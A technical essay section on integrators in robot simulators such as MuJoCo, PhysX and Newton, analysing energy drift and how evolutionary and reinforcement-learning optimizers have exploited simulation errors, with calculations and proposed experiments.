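Symplectic steps also take less computation for atoms and planets, whose masses are constant in ordinary coordinates, than for a robot described by joint angles, which usually requires solving implicit equations at each step.

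The constant-energy test is easier to carry over to robot simulation than the integrators are. A developer can switch off a simulated robot's motors, friction and contacts, let the linked bodies swing freely, and check whether the total energy stays constant. This would reveal errors in the joints or the gyroscopic terms, but not energy that enters through the feet, because contacts are switched off.

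## What robot simulators use: MuJoCo, PhysX, Isaac, Bullet, Brax and Newton

Most robot simulators use semi-implicit Euler, which Beker and colleagues call symplectic Euler. Many engines apply it to joint angles, where the inertia changes with the robot's posture, so the step is generally not symplectic despite the name.

### Engines and defaults

MuJoCo has two versions for graphics processors, MuJoCo XLA and MuJoCo Warp, which can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. NVIDIA's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, uses PhysX by default and offers Newton as an alternative, according to Isaac Sim's *Newton Physics Backend*. Newton is an open-source engine maintained by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. One of its several solvers runs MuJoCo Warp. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, can use either PhysX or Newton.

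Bullet began as a game engine, and Google built Brax for reinforcement learning on graphics processors. Drake and DART come from robotics research. Dojo, a research engine from 2022, uses a variational integrator. The table gives the main settings as of 2026, except for Dojo. "Separate bodies" means each body has its own position and orientation.

| Engine | Default step | Integrator and alternatives | Coordinates | Contact solver | Energy property |
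|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 2 ms | Euler; `implicitfast`, `implicit`, `discrete`, RK4 | Joint | Soft contacts, convex optimization | Depends on integrator |
| PhysX in Isaac Lab | 1/60 s | Semi-implicit, with optional substeps | Joint, for robots | Iterative (TGS or PGS) | No general guarantee |
| Newton | Set by user | `implicitfast` in its MuJoCo solver; several other solvers | Either | Depends on solver | Claimed for one solver |
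| Bullet | 1/240 s | Semi-implicit Euler | Either | Sequential impulses | No general guarantee |
| Brax | Set by task | Semi-implicit, position-based, or MuJoCo XLA | Either | Depends on option | No general guarantee |
| Drake | 1 ms | Semi-implicit; adaptive integrators | Joint | Compliant contacts, convex optimization | No general guarantee |
| DART 6 | 1 ms | Semi-implicit Euler | Joint | Impulses on velocities | No general guarantee |
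| Dojo (2022) | Set by user | Variational | Separate bodies | Hard contacts, interior-point method | Bounded error in smooth, frictionless motion |

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a default timestep of 2 ms. The same robot can run under different integrators in different programs. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton uses `implicitfast` unless the user or the model file specifies another integrator, whereas MuJoCo defaults to Euler.

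The choice of solver also affects how contacts behave. By default, PhysX suppresses rebounds below about 0.5 m/s, while MuJoCo Warp has no such threshold, according to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*. A difference in energy between two engines may therefore come from how they handle contacts rather than from their integrators.

Newton's Kamino solver is closer to the structure-preserving methods. Its options include the Moreau–Jean scheme, which has an energy bound for linear structures with frictionless contacts. But Kamino also uses Baumgarte terms to hold joints together, and these can add energy. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes the semi-implicit step in the stable version. *Choosing solvers* includes variational integrators among the example methods for DART 7, which is still in development.

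### MuJoCo's implicit steps

MuJoCo computes a robot's joint accelerations $a$ from

$$Ma = \tau - c + J^{\mathsf T}f.$$

Here $M$ is the inertia matrix, $\tau$ contains the motor, spring and damping forces, and $c$ contains gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, such as centrifugal and Coriolis forces. The last term converts the contact and other constraint forces $f$ into joint forces.

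Semi-implicit Euler uses the acceleration at the old velocity $v$. An implicit-in-velocity step instead looks for a new velocity that satisfies $v' = v + h\,a(v')$, with the positions held at their old values. MuJoCo approximates the solution with one Newton correction. Let $D$ be minus the derivative of the total force with respect to velocity. Then $a(v') \approx a(v) - M^{-1}D(v'-v)$, and solving for $v'$ gives

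$$v' = v + h\,(M+hD)^{-1}M\,a(v).$$

The program then moves the positions with $v'$.

For a mass $m$ with a damper of strength $c_d$, $D = c_d$ and the implicit step gives a new velocity of $v/(1+hc_d/m)$. If $hc_d/m = 3$, the implicit step reduces the velocity to a quarter, while treating the damper explicitly would reverse the velocity and double its size. The implicit step is stable but not very accurate, because the exact result is about a twentieth of the original velocity.

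MuJoCo's integrators differ mainly in what goes into $D$:

| Integrator | Contents of $D$ | Linear solve |
|---|---|---|
| `Euler` | Joint damping only | Symmetric |
| `implicitfast` | Derivatives of motor, damping and fluid forces, made symmetric; omits rotational forces except for free bodies | Symmetric, plus a small separate solve for each free body |
| `implicit` | The same derivatives without the symmetrization, plus those of rotational forces | Non-symmetric |

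If a model has no joint damping, or the user turns off implicit damping, `Euler` becomes plain semi-implicit Euler. All three omit the derivatives of contact forces. They also omit the derivatives of damping in tendons that connect different branches of the robot, because including them would make the matrix slower to factorize.

In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added the `discrete` integrator, which treats spring forces implicitly too. Let $K$ be the stiffness matrix, which gives the change in the restoring forces with position. At the end of the step the positions are $q + hv'$, so the spring forces change by about $-hKv'$. Writing $v' = v + ha$ and collecting the terms in $a$ gives

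$$(M + hD + h^2K)\,a = F(q,v) - hKv + J^{\mathsf T}f,$$

where $F$ contains all the forces except those from constraints. The same matrix, $M + hD + h^2K$, defines the effective inertia in the contact solver. The older integrators first compute contact forces with the ordinary inertia $M$ and then correct the velocity, but `discrete` finds both together.

The contact solver minimizes a convex function, so the matrix $M+hD+h^2K$ must be positive definite, meaning that $x\cdot(M+hD+h^2K)x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. MuJoCo therefore keeps only terms that act as positive damping or stiffness, including those from joint and tendon springs and dampers, motor feedback, flexible parts and fluid drag. It leaves out the derivatives of the rotational forces, so its documentation recommends `implicit` for machines where those forces dominate.

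The springs are then stable at any step size, whereas treating them explicitly requires $h$ below about $2/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the highest natural frequency. But they are also damped, because for a mass on a spring `discrete` is implicit Euler, which divides the energy by $1+h^2\omega^2$ at each step. With 2 ms steps, a frictionless spring that oscillates eight times a second loses nearly half its energy in every oscillation. Under `implicitfast`, its energy would only fluctuate. The manual describes `discrete` as "slightly more damped" below the explicit limit, which understates the loss for this spring.

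### The "symplectic Euler" label

The two-shear proof for semi-implicit Euler requires a constant mass and forces that depend only on position. Joint coordinates violate both conditions, even for a very simple robot. Take a light arm that turns on a frictionless hinge, with a mass of 1 kg that can slide along it against a spring of stiffness $k$ and slack length $r_0$. If the mass is at distance $r$ from the hinge and the arm is at angle $\varphi$, the equations of motion are

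$$\ddot r = r\dot\varphi^2 - k(r-r_0), \qquad \ddot\varphi = -\frac{2\dot r\dot\varphi}{r}.$$

The arm's inertia is $r^2$, and the terms containing $\dot\varphi$ are the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Suppose the arm turns steadily at a rate $\omega$, with the spring stretched just enough to hold the mass at constant $r$. Semi-implicit Euler reproduces this motion exactly. To see what happens to neighbouring motions, differentiate the new velocities with respect to the old ones. The determinant is

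$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2hr\omega\\ -2h\omega/r & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1+4h^2\omega^2.$$

The position update is a shear, so it preserves volume, and $r$ is the same before and after the step. Volumes in position-momentum space therefore grow by the factor $1+4h^2\omega^2$. A symplectic map preserves volume, so the step is not symplectic.

All the expansion goes into the in-and-out wobble of the mass, because turning the arm slightly, or changing its speed and the spring length to match, gives another steady rotation, which neither grows nor decays. The wobble's amplitude is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+4h^2\omega^2}$ each step. With $\omega = 10$ rad/s and a 2 ms step, a small wobble becomes about 54 times as large in ten seconds, whereas in reality it would not grow. If the program stored the mass's position in $x$ and $y$ coordinates instead, the same integrator would be symplectic and the wobble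 would stay bounded.

For this arm, `implicitfast` matches semi-implicit Euler because it omits the derivatives of the rotational forces and the arm has no damper. The `implicit` integrator includes those derivatives and divides volumes by $1+4h^2\omega^2$, so the wobble decays as fast as it grew with semi-implicit Euler.

The complicated pendulum in MuJoCo's manual fits this pattern. It diverges under `Euler` and `implicitfast` but not under RK4, and it loses energy under `implicit`. The arm example suggests that this happens because treating rotational forces explicitly amplifies small motions, while treating them implicitly damps them.

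For numerical analysts, symplectic Euler is a different step when the inertia varies. It updates the momenta $p$ instead of the velocities, using

$$p' = p - h\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}(q,p'), \qquad q' = q + h\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}(q,p').$$

For a robot in joint coordinates, the kinetic energy depends on both $q$ and $p$, so $p'$ appears on both sides of the left equation and the program has to solve for it. If the masses are constant, the right-hand side doesn't contain $p'$, and the step becomes the familiar explicit one.

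Newton calls its Featherstone solver, which works in joint coordinates, "symplectic Euler". Its documentation for another solver, SolverSemiImplicit, calls the method "a variational integrator that preserves energy". This description is more accurate than the Featherstone label because SolverSemiImplicit gives every body its own coordinates. But even without friction, semi-implicit Euler conserves a quantity close to the true energy, not the energy itself, and the argument for this doesn't cover the gyroscopic torque on spinning bodies. SolverSemiImplicit also damps rotation and the joints by default, so a simulation with those settings should lose energy.

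### Measured drift

In 2015, MuJoCo's developers Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. They measured the energy and momentum drift of a five-link chain with frictionless hinges and of a humanoid floating without gravity. RK4, which only MuJoCo offered in this comparison, conserved energy orders of magnitude better than the other methods.

The ranking was different for linear momentum. Engines with separate coordinates for every body conserved the floating humanoid's momentum better than MuJoCo did, even when MuJoCo used RK4. In separate coordinates, total momentum is a fixed weighted sum of the velocities, so equal and opposite forces cancel. In MuJoCo's joint coordinates, total momentum also depends on the posture, and errors in the posture and joint speeds can change it.

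Joint coordinates were faster for robots, though. On the five-link chain, MuJoCo's Euler integrator computed 243,000 steps per second, compared with 6,400 to 36,000 for the engines that track each body separately. An early joint-coordinate version of Bullet reached 81,400. These were 2015 versions of the engines, but the speed difference helps explain why developers chose joint coordinates even though they make a symplectic step harder.

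RK4 lost its advantage in a test dominated by contact, where a robot hand had to keep hold of an object while the arm swung. MuJoCo succeeded with steps of up to 16 ms under both Euler and RK4. The largest step that worked was 2 ms for PhysX, 0.25 ms for ODE and about 0.03 ms for Bullet. MuJoCo's limit was the same with both integrators, which suggests that the contact model mattered more than the order of the integrator.

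### What the Gymnasium tasks set

Many reinforcement-learning papers compare algorithms on a standard set of MuJoCo tasks from the Gymnasium library. The tasks' model files set the integrator and time step, and the learned controller chooses a new action only after several time steps.

| Task | Integrator | Time step | Steps per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Euler | 10 ms | 5 |
| Ant | RK4 | 10 ms | 5 |
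| Hopper | RK4 | 2 ms | 4 |
| Walker2d | RK4 | 2 ms | 4 |
| Humanoid | RK4 | 3 ms | 5 |

HalfCheetah's file doesn't specify an integrator, so it uses MuJoCo's default first-order method, with a time step five times the default. Neither this method nor RK4 is symplectic for these robots. RK4 keeps energy errors small while the robot is in the air, but each of these tasks involves repeated contact with the ground, where RK4's high order doesn't guarantee small errors.

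Results can also differ when the settings are identical. According to Gymnasium's documentation, MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of floating-point operations changes.

### Reasons for and against variational steps

MuJoCo's developers say they avoid variational integrators partly because of the computing time they take, since they need an implicit solve whenever inertia depends on posture. Speed matters because an optimizer runs the simulator over and over, and time saved on each step can be used to plan further ahead or try more candidates.

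MuJoCo's developers also prefer equations in continuous time, because the program can then use any standard integrator, including RK4, and can run the equations backwards. Another consideration is inverse dynamics, which means computing the forces that would produce a given motion. Some optimizers adjust a whole sequence of positions and need these forces at every instant. With MuJoCo's soft contacts, the inverse problem has a unique solution and is easier to solve than the forward problem.

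Erez and colleagues question the value of conservation, because motors, friction and contact with the ground keep a typical robot from conserving energy, momentum or the symplectic form. Stability with stiff parts is often more important, and semi-implicit methods with extra damping provide it with little computation.

A method that conserves energy exactly in free flight can still add energy when other forces act. This happened with the midpoint rule that MuJoCo's developers introduced for free bodies in April 2026. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the method held outside forces constant during each step, which added energy when the body was in contact or moving through a fluid. The developers restricted the method in May and replaced it in July.

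Variational integrators can compute inverse dynamics directly. Given three successive positions, the forced discrete Euler–Lagrange equation gives the impulse needed to connect them. Lee and colleagues use this calculation inside their solver. They compare the iterative solve to a feedback controller, since it measures how far the proposed motion is from satisfying the equation and then corrects the motion, which a conventional explicit step does not do.

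The `discrete` integrator also weakens MuJoCo's argument for continuous time. Its acceleration is the change in velocity divided by $h$, so it depends on the step size, as in a variational method. Inverse dynamics still works because the program inverts the same discrete equation. Gradients of the computed step are exact gradients of the simulated motion, which helps gradient-based optimizers. The developers gave up the continuous-time formulation in this option to gain stability rather than conservation.

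It is less clear whether structure-preserving integrators save time. Lee and colleagues' method needs almost six iterations per step, each about as much work as a semi-implicit step, so it saves time only if it allows steps roughly six times as large. The VIMPPI controller took much larger steps than usual, but the pendulums it controlled had no contacts.

When simulating a walking robot, contacts may limit the size of the time step more than the smooth motion does. Dojo addresses this by solving for the next state and the contact impulses together, using an interior-point method that handles hard contact and friction. Its variational equations give good energy behaviour between impacts, but it must still solve for the contacts iteratively at every time step.

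## Whether conservation by construction stops optimizers from exploiting integration error

Most robot simulators are not guaranteed to conserve energy, and many users never notice. An engineer who simulates one walking robot may never produce a motion that triggers a large error. But an optimizer tries thousands of motions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, including any that score well because of such an error.

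### Documented cases

The best-known examples come from *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a video of simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genes determined its body and the network that controlled its muscles. A run typically had a population of 300 and kept the best fifth of each generation, so 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures. The goals were swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a cube.

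According to Hayles in *The Power of Simulation*, a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum let some creatures evolve paddle-like limbs and move by hitting themselves with them. Other creatures touched the corners of two of their own body parts together, and an error in the collision code threw them into the air.

The clearest case of integration error involved swimming creatures. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked for ordinary motion but made large errors in fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and swam at unrealistic speeds. In a passage that Hayles quotes, Sims warned that energy leaks, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

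The published version of the simulator used a more accurate Runge–Kutta method that estimated its own error and adapted the step size but did not conserve energy by construction. After the repairs, Sims evolved many swimmers and walkers that did not depend on such errors. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a later re-implementation with an off-the-shelf physics engine and warns of deficiencies in such engines.

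An optimizer can exploit the time step itself. In a later experiment with evolved soft robots, the simulator used larger steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution favoured bodies with few cells because their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The engine then pushed these cells out with energy that no muscle had supplied, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers changed the step-size rule, raised the minimum body size and added damping at the ground.

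Learned controllers have produced similar results. For *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot modelled on Gymnasium's Ant task. In early experiments, controllers trained in MuJoCo scored well by jittering the feet, but jittering did not move the real robot. The team adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until high-frequency motor commands no longer made the robot slide. They also slowed the motors' response, using a time constant of 0.12 seconds.

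Lupu and colleagues used `implicitfast` in the final simulation but did not test the integrator separately, so the case does not show whether integration error contributed. In a later test on the real robot, all ten controllers walked in the right direction. The one with the best simulated score came sixth, so the simulation was still inaccurate enough to change the ranking.

### A reconstruction of the twitching

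The accounts of the twitching swimmers do not explain where the energy came from. The reconstruction below starts with a muscle that applies a constant force $F$ to a part of mass $m$ for one step.

Explicit Euler moves the part with its old velocity $v$, so $\Delta q = hv$, and then sets $v' = v + hF/m$. The kinetic energy changes by

$$\tfrac12m(v'^2-v^2) = hFv + \frac{h^2F^2}{2m} = F\,\Delta q + \frac{h^2F^2}{2m}.$$

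The first term on the right is the muscle's work. The second is energy with no physical source, and it is positive whether the muscle speeds the part up or slows it down. For a force of 10 N, a mass of 0.01 kg and a step of 0.01 s, it is 0.5 J per step, or 50 W.

Semi-implicit Euler moves the part with the new velocity, so $\Delta q = hv'$. The speed is the same, but the sign of the error reverses:

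$$\tfrac12m(v'^2-v^2) = F\,\Delta q - \frac{h^2F^2}{2m}.$$

A method with an exact discrete power balance uses the average velocity, so the kinetic energy changes by exactly $F\,\Delta q$. The table shows one step from rest.

| | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler | Exact power balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Speed afterwards | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Work by the muscle | 0 J | 1 J | 0.5 J |
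| Kinetic energy gained | 0.5 J | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |
| Energy without a source | +0.5 J | −0.5 J | 0 J |

The error matters because a joint has a limited range. Over a stroke of 10 cm, a force of 10 N should give the part 1 J of kinetic energy and a speed of 14 m/s. With explicit Euler, the part reaches the end of the stroke after two steps with 2 J and a speed of 20 m/s, while semi-implicit Euler gets it there after one step with 0.5 J.

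The formula may also explain why small parts were useful. The spurious energy is inversely proportional to the mass, and under Sims's published rules a joint's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two parts it connected. Evolution could therefore shrink a limb without weakening its muscle. For a limb that turns on a hinge, the moment of inertia replaces the mass. Halving every dimension of the limb divides its moment of inertia by 32, so the same torque produces 32 times as much spurious energy.

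A fast limb still needs something to push against. In Sims's water model, each surface felt a drag proportional to its area and speed, and this drag is a second possible source of energy. If the drag force is $-cv$, an explicit step changes the kinetic energy by

$$-hcv^2 + \frac{h^2c^2v^2}{2m} = -hcv^2\left(1-\frac{hc}{2m}\right).$$

If $hc > 2m$, the drag makes the part move faster. For the 10-gram part, this happens when $c$ exceeds 2 N·s/m, even if the muscle does nothing. Semi-implicit Euler has the same problem because it also computes the drag from the old velocity. With an exact power balance, the drag removes energy $hc\bar v^2$, where $\bar v$ is the average velocity, so it cannot add energy. Rapidly tumbling parts could also have gained energy through the explicit gyroscopic torque.

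Greater accuracy alone would fix part of this. Any Runge–Kutta method of order 2 or higher handles a constant force exactly, so its muscle surplus is zero. With drag, fixed-step RK4 only raises the limit on $hc/m$ from 2 to about 2.8, but an error estimate like the one in Sims's later integrator would normally shorten the step before $hc/m$ reached that limit. The twitching is therefore good evidence against explicit Euler, but weak evidence that optimizers need a simulator that conserves energy exactly.

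### Pumping a bounded error with timed forces

A symplectic integrator keeps the energy error bounded if the forces come from one fixed energy function, because it conserves a nearby energy called the modified Hamiltonian. This theorem does not cover a controller, which keeps changing the forces. When a motor switches on, the energy function changes, and so does the modified Hamiltonian.

For semi-implicit Euler, the modified Hamiltonian from earlier gives the size of the effect. A constant motor force $F$ adds $-Fq$ to the potential energy, which changes the first-order correction by $+\tfrac h2Fv$. Let the motor switch on when the velocity is $v_{\text{on}}$ and off when it is $v_{\text{off}}$. Apart from the motor's real work, the modified energy then changes by

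$$-\frac{hF}{2}\,(v_{\text{off}}-v_{\text{on}})$$

to first order in $h$. If the force stays on, this change remains bounded as long as the velocity does. But a controller can switch the force repeatedly and collect a gain each time, by pushing in one direction while a spring turns the mass back the other way.

For example, a unit mass on a spring of frequency 1 passes the slack point at speed 1. The step $h=1$ is large but stable. The motor pushes outwards with a constant force of 1 until the mass returns to the slack point.

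| Step | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (motor on) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 (motor off) | 0 | −2 |

The force is constant and the mass ends where it began, so a real motor would do no net work here and the mass would return at speed 1. In the simulation, it returns at speed 2, with four times the energy. On the other side, an outward force of 2 doubles the speed again. Without the motor, the energy would stay within a fixed band forever.

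At ordinary step sizes, the gain is smaller. If the mass returns to the slack point exactly at the end of a step, its speed has grown by $hF/m$. For 1 kg, 1 N and 0.01 s, this is 0.01 m/s per half-swing. The speed grows because the integrator applies the motor force to the velocity before it moves the mass, which is roughly equivalent to switching the motor half a step early. A real motor could also add energy by switching early, but it would have to do the work. If the reward function penalizes force times displacement, the simulated controller incurs no penalty.

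Störmer–Verlet avoids this if the program holds the motor force constant over the whole step, including both half-kicks. On a linear spring, the mass then returns at its original speed. A smaller error remains if the stiffness varies with position. Suppose the motor puts in an amount of work $W$ where the stiffness is $k_{\text{soft}}$ and takes the same amount out where it is $k_{\text{stiff}}$. The $h^2$ term of the modified Hamiltonian then gives a gain of about

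$$\frac{h^2}{12m}\,(k_{\text{stiff}}-k_{\text{soft}})\,W$$

per cycle. If the stiff region has $h\omega = 0.5$ and the other is very soft, this is 2% of $W$. At $h\omega = 0.1$, it is 0.08%. These are calculations, and none of the documented exploits is known to have worked this way.

Timing does not help the controller if the power balance is exact. For a motor force $F_n$ in step $n$, adding up the steps gives

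$$H_N-H_0 = \sum_n F_n\,\Delta q_n - \text{losses},$$

for any sequence of forces and even if the step size changes. A constant push that ends where it began supplies nothing. In practice, the result is only as accurate as the solver, so an optimizer might instead favour motions on which the solver converges badly. A simulator can guard against this by recording the leftover error and rejecting steps where it is too large.

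### Which exploits would remain

The table applies these results to the documented cases and to some failures from earlier sections.

| Exploit | Effect of conservation by construction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching light parts | Closed by an exact power balance | Kinetic energy rises only by the muscle's work |
| Drag that adds energy | Closed by an exact power balance | Losses are never negative |
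| Timed switching of forces | Closed by an exact power balance, reduced by symplectic steps | The symplectic gain shrinks with $h$ or $h^2$ |
| Moving by hitting oneself | Closed if collisions conserve momentum | Energy conservation alone is not enough |
| Sinking into the ground | Reduced, and closed only if the balance includes contact | The push-out can add energy separately |
| Jittering feet | Unknown | The contact model may allow the motion |
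| A faulty force or energy model | Untouched | The integrator conserves the wrong quantity |
| Skipping over a barrier | Untouched | The energy is right but the path is wrong |
| Tall bodies that fall over | Untouched | The motion is physically correct |

An energy check is not enough to catch the self-hitting creatures, because their muscles can legitimately supply the kinetic energy they need to move. The fault is that forces inside the body have changed its total momentum. To prevent this, the collision code must apply equal and opposite impulses at the same point, and the integrator must preserve the resulting momentum balance.

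An integrator cannot correct a wrong model. In one evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the best solution placed every atom at the same point, which the energy model did not rule out. An energy-conserving simulation of that model would have conserved the same wrong energy. In another case, evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier made a force calculation overflow. The program then recorded a force of zero and gave them a perfect score.

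Exact conservation can even hide an error. The discrete gradient method, for example, carried a mass past a hill that the mass lacked the energy to climb. An optimizer that can choose stiffnesses and speeds might find motions that skip over obstacles in the same way. A developer would have to repeat the simulation with much smaller time steps to catch them.

Sims wanted creatures that walked, but some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Their speed came from real potential energy, not a simulation error, so the remedy was to let each body settle before measuring its speed.

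### Invariants as a fault detector

Developers can use conservation laws to check a simulator even if it does not conserve energy by construction. In September 2026, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this idea in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. A polynomial invariant is a polynomial in the state variables that stays constant during the motion. For instance, $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta-1$ is zero for every joint angle $\theta$, and the energy of a frictionless, unpowered machine is constant.

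One of their test systems was Acrobot, the harder of the two pendulums in the VIMPPI experiment. Gymnasium's version uses RK4 with a time step of 0.2 seconds. At that step, the integration error in the energy was larger than the change caused by a 30% error in a physical parameter, so the check could not locate errors in a link's mass or length.

| Time step (s) | Relative energy drift | Smallest mass or length error located |
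|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as distributed) | $3.55\times10^{-3}$ | None, up to 30% |
| 0.05 | $4.19\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | 0.1% or less |

Because of the drift, an energy check at the standard step would miss many other faults, but the drift does not show that controllers exploit Acrobot's integration error.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael introduced 15 known faults into simulations of Acrobot and of a two-joint arm called Reacher, including wrong masses, a missing Coriolis term and scrambled observations. At finer steps and without measurement noise, the method identified the violated condition in all 15 cases, and the responsible parameter in all seven cases where a single parameter was wrong. With a noise level of $10^{-3}$, the better version of the test identified the violated condition in 12 cases, and the method identified the right parameter in only two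 of the seven.

Most of the benefit came from checking several named conditions separately. A standard statistical test on the same errors located 14 of the 15 faults. The checks also revealed that Reacher, as distributed, reports the joint angles and the fingertip position from slightly different moments in the step. The resulting error is about $6\times10^{-9}$, far too small to affect training.

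Invariants helped much less with prediction. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 neural networks to predict Acrobot's motion, with different penalties for violating the invariants. None of the penalties kept the predictions accurate for longer. The unpenalized networks stayed accurate for 45.9 steps on average, and the strongest penalty reduced this by 37 steps. This is only indirect evidence about integrators, because a training penalty encourages a network to satisfy a condition, whereas a conserving integrator enforces it. But it fits the earlier examples in which a simulation had the right energy but the wrong motion.

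They also used the energy in a reward that guided a controller to swing Acrobot up. Training worked about as well when a mass in the energy formula was wrong by 100%. Successful training is therefore poor evidence that a simulator's energy is correct.

A power-balance check also has to use the right velocity. If it uses the velocity at the start of each step, a constant force gives a false surplus of exactly $h^2F^2/2m$ per step, even when the simulated motion is exact. Explicit Euler's real surplus is the same size. Averaging the power at the start and end of the step, as Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael do, reduces the error to order $h^3$.

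Their method does not cover walking robots with frequent contact. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, it found no simple polynomial invariants, so it cannot check the kind of motion in which the soft robot and Open Ant exploits occurred.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have taken a known exploit and changed only the integrator, keeping the same optimizer, model and time step. The claim that conservation by construction prevents exploitation therefore rests on proofs and small calculations.

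Two experiments described earlier come close to testing this. In the satellite problem of Junge, Marsden and Ober-Blöbaum, integration error distorted the solver's results when it used Euler's method, but the ordinary midpoint rule removed most of the problem, which suggests that accuracy mattered more than conservation. The VIMPPI experiment also changed the integrator while keeping the same planner, but it measured how long a pendulum stayed upright, not how much spurious energy the planner used.

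A direct test could start with evolved swimmers, because they need no ground contact. Researchers would run the same evolutionary search with explicit Euler, semi-implicit Euler, RK4 and a discrete gradient method, using the same random seeds and muscle limits. They would then replay the winners with time steps a hundred times smaller and measure how much each score fell. RK4 is essential because it is accurate without conserving energy exactly. A second set of runs should give each method the same computing time, since RK4 could then use smaller steps than a method that needs an iterative solve.

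The calculations above suggest that the winners evolved under explicit Euler would lose the most. They don't show whether the discrete gradient method would do better than RK4, whose errors in smooth motion may already be too small for evolution to exploit.
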